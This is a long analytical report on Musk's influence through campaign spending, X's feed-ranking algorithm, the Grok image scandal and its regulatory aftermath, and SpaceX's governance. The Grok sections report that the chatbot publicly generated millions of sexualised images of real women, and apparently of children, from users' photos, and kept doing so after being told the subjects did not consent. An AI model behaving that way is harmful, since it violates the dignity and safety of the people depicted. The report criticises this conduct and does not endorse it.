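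The best argument for limits is that large gifts can buy access to politicians and deter opposition, rather than that they win votes. The court in *SpeechNow* assumed that a gift to an independent group gives politicians no reason to favour the donor. That is hard to believe when $158 million went to one candidate's cause through a fund close to his party's Senate leaders. A cap on gifts to super PACs would leave Musk free to say whatever he liked. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap in 2024 with about three quarters of the vote, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2025, and its supporters appealed. Even if the Supreme Court allowed such caps, *Buckley* would still let Musk buy his own advertisements. Only a reversal of that ruling or a constitutional amendment could stop him, and an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states.

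Stricter disclosure would face fewer legal obstacles, since eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules. Candidates already have to report contributions of $1,000 or more within 48 hours in the last weeks before an election. If the same rule had applied all year to very large gifts to super PACs, Texans would have learned of Musk's first $75 million by 11 September. The public did not learn of his last $41 million until a month after the election. Arizona requires groups that spend heavily on its elections to name the original source of their money, which makes it harder for donors to hide behind a nonprofit or a shell company.

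When donations are disclosed, people may punish donors for their opinions. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of risk in 1958 when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The Texas Democratic chair's talk of retribution is a reminder that officials can punish donors too. This risk is a good reason to protect small donors and people who face real threats, but a much weaker reason to hide the identity of someone who gives tens of millions of dollars, because voters need to know whom a politician may feel indebted to.

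Public funding could reduce candidates' dependence on rich donors without restricting anyone's speech. New York City, for example, matches small donations from residents at up to eight to one. But no plausible programme could equal $212 million in a single race, and neither public funding nor a donation cap would affect what Musk posts on X.

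## How X's ranking of posts affects politics under one owner

Candidates can counter Musk's money with their own advertising, but they can't counter a change in how X ranks posts. X shows people its For You feed by default, and software written by a company Musk controls picks and orders the posts in it for each user. There is good evidence that this feed moved some users' opinions to the right in 2023, but much weaker evidence that Musk intended it to.

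### How X scores a post

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the process through the code that X published in 2025. When someone opens the feed, X gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the person follows and others that its models expect to be of interest. It drops any that are more than 48 hours old or that the person has already seen. A model then predicts how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on, making 15 predictions in all. X combines these into a score:

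score = (sum of each probability × its weight) × adjustments

An adjustment raises or lowers the scores of a whole class of posts. With the code's default settings, for example, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply.

The weights that X's ranking gives to likes and replies can favour some kinds of content without referring to politics. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, while a political insult has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the insult 0.29. If replies counted the same as likes, the photo would score higher, at 0.101 to the insult's 0.03.

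An owner can therefore change the choice of posts, the weights, the adjustments, the filters or the model's training. The 2023 code quadrupled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for their followers and doubled them for everyone else. Outsiders can spot an adjustment like that in published code, but not a preference a model learned in training. Musk announces some of the changes himself. In October 2026 he said X was developing models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

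### Musk's own posts

The most direct report of Musk intervening in the ranking dates from February 2023, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got 29 million views and Musk's own got 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, reported that about 80 people worked on the problem after Musk's deputies threatened to fire the engineers. By the next afternoon, the software was multiplying the score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempting them from the usual filters.

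Musk called the article reporting a boost to his own posts "bogus", according to Fortune (2023). In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he said his figures for the past six months disproved it, and he mentioned a brief bug. But the article is probably right about the boost, because users saw their feeds fill with his posts that Monday and he joked about it the next day. We can learn little about politics from this, because his motive was apparently vanity. According to Fortune (2023), Platformer reported a month later on a list of 35 favoured accounts that included the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

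A score 1,000 times higher puts a post at the top of the feed but doesn't give it 1,000 times as many readers. By the Tuesday, X had reduced the multiplier but not removed it, and Platformer described the views of Musk's posts that day as only at the high end of his recent average. Users' complaints may have prompted the reduction, and no outside body had a say in it.

Musk's posts may have received a second boost during the 2024 election campaign. In a preprint, the media researchers Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with his posts to that of other prominent accounts and found a sudden break in the trend around 13 July 2024. After that date, his posts got about 138 percent more views and 238 percent more reposts, a bigger rise than the other accounts had. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more likes or reposts.

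Musk endorsed Trump that day because a gunman had just tried to kill Trump, as heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* notes. The shooting would have drawn readers to Trump's best-known supporters even without a change to X's code. Views of Republicans' posts rose without a matching rise in likes, which is weak evidence that the code did change, since keen new readers would normally like the posts as well as view them. Tech Policy Press rightly called the findings preliminary.

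### Audits with test accounts

Researchers can also create accounts and record what X shows them. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) set up 12 accounts that neither followed Musk nor engaged with his posts. X showed all 12 one of his posts within two sessions, and his posts appeared in about 90 percent of sessions overall. X recommended Musk widely, though a very popular account might appear often even without special treatment.

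For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts for six weeks around the election and collected more than nine million posts. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other. New accounts with no political history saw right-leaning feeds.

The largest audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024 and used AI to make them behave more like people. On each account, a language model played one of 14 characters based on census data and a survey of political types. It chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both the For You feed and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Across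 more than 200,000 viewings, For You showed a higher proportion of toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than Following. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts, and it showed right-leaning characters fewer of them.

These audits can't show whether anyone's opinions changed. They also took place just after Trump won, which may itself have made popular posts lean right. Writing for a conservative media-watchdog site, Schneider (2025) claims in *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time* that X boosts Democratic members of Congress over Republican ones. This could be true alongside the findings of Morosini and colleagues, who counted right-leaning posts by anyone, not just politicians.

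### The randomised experiment

The best evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment conducted without X's involvement. Between July and September 2023, the researchers paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological one, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

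| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to For You | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

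Switching off X's ranking of posts had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on made users' opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, so most of the shift was among Republicans and independents.

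This happened even though the For You feed contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Compared with the chronological feed, it raised the share of conservative posts by about 20 percent and the share of liberal posts by about 3 percent. It cut posts from news organisations by 58 percent and showed more from political activists.

The estimated effects of switching on the algorithmic feed come from about 1,200 people who had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and they may react differently from people who keep the default. The estimates are also imprecise, and the effect on priorities, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The experiment ended ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, so it can't reveal anything he may have done for the campaign.

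### Why Facebook and Instagram gave a different answer

During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move random samples of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Each platform's study included more than 20,000 people. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the apps and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

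The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Meta's experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to For You contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. If their explanation is right, Meta's experiment came years too late to detect the main effect. Researchers could test the idea by giving the algorithm to Facebook users who had never had it, but there are hardly any such users.

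Other differences may matter too. Opinions are harder to shift late in a presidential campaign, X is a more political network, and its owner has different aims. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study, so its normal feed might have had a bigger effect.

Another independent experiment shows that the order of posts alone can affect how people feel about the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Those feelings shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

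### Favouritism or a side effect

Twitter's feed already leaned to the right before Musk bought the company. In 2021, company researchers led by Ferenc Huszár published a study comparing users who saw the algorithmic feed with a group Twitter had kept on the chronological feed since 2016. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. The owners and managers at the time had no obvious reason to want that.

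A feed that rewards engagement could produce this tilt without anyone intending it. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes a study of 715 American users in autumn 2024. Replies were only 6.8 percent of their interactions, but seemed to influence the feed more than likes did. People often reply to posts that anger them, so the feed showed them more of those posts, and this happened most to Democrats. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said he didn't know whether that was because X had more right-wing content or because Democrats argue more.

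X's published code contains no sign of a party preference. X's Grok model can label posts as left, right or neutral, but Bekavac and Mayer found that no released part of the ranking uses these labels. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model can learn a preference that nobody programmed. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour his worldview, since the model has learned that anger keeps people on X.

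The tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured was therefore probably mostly a side effect, while the boost to Musk's own posts was probably deliberate. But once researchers have published a tilt, an owner who could change the ranking weights and doesn't is choosing to keep it.

### Zuckerberg's change of rules in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrections instead. Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about immigration and gender, and limited automatic removals mainly to the most serious violations. It began recommending more political content, reversing its policy of the previous few years. Some of the new rules applied immediately, and more than three billion people used Meta's apps every day.

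Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta had removed too many harmless posts. He had a point about the removals. Meta later reported, based on its own data, that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and harassment had risen slightly.

Hardly anyone could have overruled Mark Zuckerberg on the changes to Meta's moderation policy, because he controls most of the company's shareholder votes. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, can reverse decisions on individual posts but can only advise on policy. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, was asked whether the changes were a response to his threats and answered, "Probably." If so, an elected politician influenced what billions of people could post, without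 passing a law that a court could review.

### Newspapers, exit and earlier owners

Defenders of Musk can say that media owners have always had politics. *Elon Musk algorithmically boosted Republican accounts on X* compares him with Rupert Murdoch, who owned Fox News. The comparison is meant as criticism, but it also shows that democracies have lived with such owners before. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that received it, enough to matter in a close election. Critics can point to the slant of a newspaper or channel because it shows everyone the same thing. Slant is harder to show on X because each user sees a different feed and nobody outside the company can see them all.

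Musk's power is also limited because users can leave X for rivals such as Threads or Bluesky, or switch to the Following feed in a second. But people who leave lose their audience unless others move too, and they are still affected by how the remaining users vote. Switching feeds did not undo the effect on opinions in the 2023 experiment.

Twitter's previous managers also made political choices. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, and in January 2021 it banned Trump. Twitter reversed the first decision within two days, and Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, later called it a mistake. Conservatives had reason to distrust that power, and it would be inconsistent to object only now that the owner is on the right. The main difference is that Dorsey answered to a board that could dismiss him.

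American law mostly favors the owners. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms exercise free speech when they select and arrange users' posts, and that a government can't interfere just to achieve a better balance of opinions. So Congress probably couldn't order X to rank posts neutrally, even if people agreed on what neutral meant.

### Access to the data

Outsiders could settle much of the question of how X's ranking affects politics if they had the company's records, but access has become harder since Musk bought it. In 2023 X ended researchers' free access to its data and reportedly began charging $42,000 a month or more for large volumes. Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track popular posts, in August 2024.

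X has published more code than its rivals, and Musk promised in January 2026 to release updates every month, according to PPC Land. But Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depends on something X withheld. One is the set of 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the release. Leibniz-HBI notes that the January 2026 release also seems to lack the weights. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code.

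Companies have fair reasons to keep some ranking weights and user data secret, because spammers could exploit the weights and researchers could leak private data. The Digital Services Act addresses these concerns by giving vetted researchers supervised access to non-public data. The European Commission has fined X, partly over researchers' access. But the law covers risks within the EU, and most studies of X's political effects concern Americans, who have no equivalent right to the data.

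The most useful records would be a dated log of every change to the ranking weights and adjustments, and results from a random group of users whose feeds X left unadjusted. Twitter had such a group when Huszár's team did its study. A log for July 2024 could show whether anyone raised the ranking of Musk's posts on the day he endorsed Trump.

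## Grok's sexualised images and how regulators responded

In late December 2025, X users began asking the Grok chatbot's account to alter photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly on X. X restricted the tool within about two weeks. Eleven months later, apparently neither the British nor the EU regulator had decided whether the company had broken the law.

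### How researchers counted the images

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that demand for Grok's images surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper used AI models to classify 525,000 of them and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

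The figure of about 23,000 images of children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI for some of the sorting, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 likely to show children. Those 101 images are about 0.5 percent of the sample, which scales up to 23,338 images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

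The estimate is based on only 101 images, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes about people's ages could cause a larger error. The centre also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of the images may not have been illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, therefore goes too far in writing that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately examined more than 20,000 images and found that 2 percent seemed to show someone aged 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualised. This is compatible with the centre's 0.5 percent, but it also relies on an AI model's guesses about age.

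It is unclear who decided how weak Grok's safeguards would be. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report from March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. On 6 January, X's head of product said that use of the network had just reached a record, without mentioning the images. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered weaker safeguards, but he publicised the tool and could presumably have had it switched off as soon as the abuse became obvious.

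### What British and EU law require

Britain's Online Safety Act and the DSA both focus more on how platforms manage risk than on how they handle individual posts. The British law requires X to assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content, and to update that assessment before making a significant change to the service. X must also take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious illegal material, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and must quickly remove any it knows about. Ofcom (2026) stressed that it does not tell platforms which posts to take down.

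Under the DSA, X must assess its risks at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had made these assessments for Grok. A third law, the EU's AI Act, has applied to such tools only since 2 December 2026.

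| Law | Maximum fine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Grok on X, but little of what the standalone app does |
| DSA | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover | Grok as part of X |
| AI Act ban | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater | Any AI system offered in the EU that makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards |

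The British law has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the law generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person in private unless the image is pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, but that law is aimed mainly at users.

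### The responses in order

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers | Reported the images to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Gave X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | X | Limited Grok's image-making on X to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
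| 14 January | X | Said Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened DSA proceedings over Grok |
| 3 February | French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview |
| February–March | Ofcom | Scheduled tests of Grok using its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its investigation to illegal content |
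| 2 December | EU | Began applying the AI Act ban |

The French case is criminal, so prosecutors can search offices and pursue Musk personally, whereas Ofcom and the Commission are investigating the company. Musk called the search a political attack.

By October, Ofcom had found a gap in X's age checks that let some unverified accounts open age-restricted pornography under certain conditions. X closed the gap immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case without making a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). A regulator can therefore sometimes get a product changed just by investigating it. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal images. If it concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X reply before making a final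 one.

The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't say who ran the tests or when, so the findings are weak evidence of how Grok behaved in October. It also covers X's promise to Ofcom in May to review reports of hate and terrorist content faster. X met the speed targets, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well X handled such content.

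### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA assessed Grok. The first was due in August 2023, before xAI released the chatbot, but X had built Grok into its service by the time of the later two, which makes their omission harder to excuse. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls on it as managed.

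X could argue that Grok was the product of another company, xAI, and that an annual report could not have covered an image-editing feature that came later. Vergnolle replies that the DSA covers Grok on X either as part of X's service or as a related system. This seems right for an account that posts pictures publicly on X. The law also requires a separate assessment before a risky feature launches, because annual reports can miss it. Whether X sent the Commission one for Grok may be the simplest part of the case to prove.

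In the first half of 2026, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, partly because Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of studying its own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). The Commission has also called one of Meta's assessments "incomplete and arbitrary", though only in preliminary findings. Leaving a product out of an assessment looks worse than assessing it badly. A thorough report would not necessarily have prevented the abuse, but it would have required someone at X to write down what could go wrong.

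### The December 2025 fine and American pressure

The Commission had fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, more than three weeks before the surge in images, in a case unrelated to Grok. The case concerned X's archive of advertisements, its obstruction of researchers, and its paid blue ticks, which could mislead people into thinking that X had verified an account. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had approved X's plan to comply. The approval did not settle anything about Grok.

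US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the DSA, and on Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In September 2026 the US government said it would support X's attempt to overturn the fine in court, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

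The Commission still opened the Grok case a month after the visa bans. American pressure may have slowed the case since then, but the Commission's usual pace could equally explain the delay. The Commission took two years to reach the €120 million fine, and at that rate it would decide on Grok in January 2028.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

EU legislators moved faster than the Commission's investigators, agreeing in May 2026 on a ban that began to apply less than a year after the affair. The ban covers AI systems meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real, identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose system is also illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and it lacks reasonable safeguards, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Grok as it worked in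 early January would very probably have failed that test.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but enforcement could well be patchy, because by June only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce it. Gaps in national enforcement matter less for Grok, because the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

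### Whether pressure or law changed Grok first

After publicity about the images, X put image-making behind a paywall on 8 January. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had yet opened a formal case, and no court or regulator had ordered X to act. The paywall greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make them. X introduced a broader restriction six days later, after the outcry had grown and Ofcom had begun its investigation.

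But X was under legal threat throughout. Ofcom had written to it three days before the paywall, French ministers had gone to prosecutors, and India's government had sent a formal notice, as Zeale reported. When X announced the broader restriction, it said it would also block all users from making such images in places where they are illegal. This is fairly direct evidence that the law influenced X's changes.

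Conger and colleagues found that the standalone Grok app still let users make sexual content in private after X had restricted Grok's public account. Ofcom had little power over the app, but the app's images were also much less visible, so either weaker regulation or less publicity could explain why it changed more slowly. Publicity probably made X act quickly, and the prospect of fines and blocks gave it a reason not to wait for the outcry to pass, but neither helped the people in the images posted during the first two weeks.

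### Brazil's block of X in 2024

A state can force X to comply much faster, as Brazil did in 2024. In April Musk said X would defy orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, to block accounts that Moraes accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X closed its Brazilian office in August. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country, and two days later he ordered internet providers to block X. He also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to cover X's fines. X named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid the fines. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

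The block did serious harm to free speech. More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to a lawful service over a dispute about a small number of accounts, and anyone who reached X through a virtual private network risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Many of the orders against accounts were secret, and critics objected that Moraes was both leading the inquiries and ruling on them. His defenders replied that a company can't choose which court orders to obey, and that a panel of five judges had unanimously upheld the block. The critics have the better case on secrecy and the fines for ordinary users, but the defenders have the better case on whether X had to comply.

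Moraes could act quickly partly because he only had to show that X had disobeyed an order. Ofcom has to show that X's safety systems were inadequate, which takes longer. It can ask a court to block a site while a case is open, but it says the law sets a high bar for this because of the effect on free expression. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported that Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech when only an investigation was under way. The accusation is a weak defence of sexualised images of children, but it would have been stronger against a block on all of X.

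In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but left the rest of X online, which was less drastic than blocking the whole platform. Letting regulators suspend one feature during an investigation would leave most lawful speech unaffected, though officials could still misuse this power without prompt review of their reasons. The DSA already lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, but X had restricted Grok's public account 12 days before the Commission opened its case.

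## Who inside a company can overrule its chief executive

Regulators spent most of 2026 investigating Grok's images, but a board of directors could in principle have ordered the tool switched off in an afternoon. Directors can learn of a company's plans before any regulator does, and they can act without proving that anyone broke the law. But X and Grok now belong to SpaceX, where Musk controls most of the votes and the directors can't dismiss him.

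### Supervoting shares at SpaceX

Most listed companies give every share one vote. A dual-class company sells the public shares with one vote each and keeps supervoting shares, which carry several, for its founder and other insiders. At SpaceX a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten, so a holder's portion of the votes is:

(holder's Class A + 10 × holder's Class B) ÷ (all Class A + 10 × all Class B)

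The numbers for Musk come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its June share sale.

| | Class A | Class B | All shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 0.85 billion | 5.22 billion | 6.07 billion | 53.04 billion |
| Everyone, including Musk | 7.38 billion | 5.70 billion | 13.08 billion | 64.34 billion |
| Musk's portion | 11.5% | 91.6% | 46.4% | 82.4% |

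This confirms the 82.4 percent that SpaceX gave for Musk's voting power after the offering. Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reported his ownership instead, which was 48.4 percent as of 30 June, including 350 million shares he could acquire by exercising options. Without those shares he owned about 46 percent, so the higher figure doesn't mean he had bought more.

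In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that Musk held 79 percent of SpaceX's votes and 42 percent of its equity. The prospectus gives nearly the same figures for the period before the offering if one excludes 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk can already vote but keeps only if he meets certain conditions.

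Musk could sell most of his stake and stay in charge. Class B holders elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, so Musk needs to keep only slightly more than that, or about 3.6 percent of the company, to continue choosing most of the board. He has agreed not to sell any shares until June 2027.

### Removing Musk or suing him

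Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so nobody can remove him without his consent. He can also replace most of the board by signing a document, without notice or a meeting. Even so, a SpaceX committee held out over the terms of the Tesla merger in December, which shows that directors can have some influence in a company like this.

The risk of a lawsuit usually discourages a controlling owner from abusing such power. SpaceX's bylaws reduce that risk in several ways:

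- Shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf must together own 3 percent of its shares. At the offering price of $135, that was about $53 billion worth.
- Shareholder disputes go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if the courts refuse to send them there. Shareholders give up jury trials, and can bring class actions only if SpaceX agrees.
- Under a Texas law that SpaceX has adopted, shareholders suing a director generally have to prove something like fraud or intentional misconduct. Carelessness isn't enough.

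Even bringing a proposal to the annual meeting is difficult, because its sponsor must solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent, so the sponsor has to solicit Musk as well.

The 3 percent threshold at SpaceX would have blocked a suit like the one Richard Tornetta brought at Tesla. Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued in Delaware in 2018 over a pay package for Musk that was later worth about $56 billion. A judge cancelled the package in January 2024, after a trial at which directors had to explain under oath how they had set it. Two weeks after the ruling, SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay in December 2025.

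Companies fairly complain that lawyers can file such suits over almost any large decision in the hope of a fee. SpaceX said its rules would make the application of Texas law more consistent, but conceded that courts might refuse to enforce some of them. Mark Uyeda, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a simpler answer, which Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control* sums up as "don't buy the shares". That works for people who pick their own stocks, but less well for anyone whose pension is in an index fund, which has to buy whatever is in the index.

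### The SEC's case over Musk's Twitter shares

Shareholders also rely on the SEC to make large investors disclose their stakes. When Musk was buying Twitter shares in early 2022, anyone who acquired more than 5 percent of a listed company and might try to influence it had ten days to disclose the stake. Such news tends to raise the share price. The SEC alleged that Musk disclosed his stake 11 days late and meanwhile bought more than $500 million of shares from people who didn't know about it, saving himself $150 million.

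Musk's lawyer said that in December 2024 the SEC asked for more than $200 million over Musk's Twitter stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). The SEC sued the next month, just before Trump took office. In May 2026 it dropped its demand for $150 million and agreed to accept $1.5 million. The money comes from a trust whose sole trustee and beneficiary is Musk. The trust neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the SEC agreed to dismiss the case against Musk himself, according to its *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026).

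Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the deal on 8 July despite what she called "red flags" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement*). The SEC admitted it had never settled such a case with a trust alone. But a judge can't reject a settlement merely for being lenient, and Sooknanan wrote that whether the government had done enough was for citizens "to decide at the ballot box".

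The SEC replied that the penalty was the largest ever for this kind of violation and that the agency had not historically recovered profits in such cases. Its lawyers cited the risk of losing and almost a year of negotiations, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’* (2026). But Musk's lawyer had told the judge that the SEC's lawyers were not "fully read in" when the agency changed its complaint.

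The drop from $200 million to $1.5 million is decent evidence that the change of administration helped Musk, but much weaker evidence that he asked for help, since the SEC's new leaders may have wanted smaller penalties in general. The penalty is 1 percent of the alleged saving and came more than four years after the purchases, and none of it goes to the people who sold too cheaply.

Twitter's former shareholders did better in a separate class action about Musk's conduct after he announced the takeover. In March 2026, a San Francisco jury found him liable for defrauding them, according to KTVU's *Elon Musk hit with $1.5M fine in Twitter disclosures settlement* (2026). SpaceX's bylaws would bar its own shareholders from bringing a similar claim as a class action or before a jury.

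### Zuckerberg's votes and Altman's return

Zuckerberg controls more than 61 percent of Meta's votes but owns only about 13 percent of the company, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Unlike SpaceX's directors, who cannot formally dismiss Musk, Meta's directors can formally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. The proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share, ideally within seven years, but Zuckerberg can defeat any such proposal alone. According to a summary by Boardroom Alpha, management answered that the present structure lets the company think long term and that independent directors provide oversight.

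Mark Zuckerberg sometimes listens to investors. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because he was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. He then cut about 21,000 jobs, and the shares nearly tripled in 2023. But he kept spending on virtual reality, and other shareholders could not make him stop.

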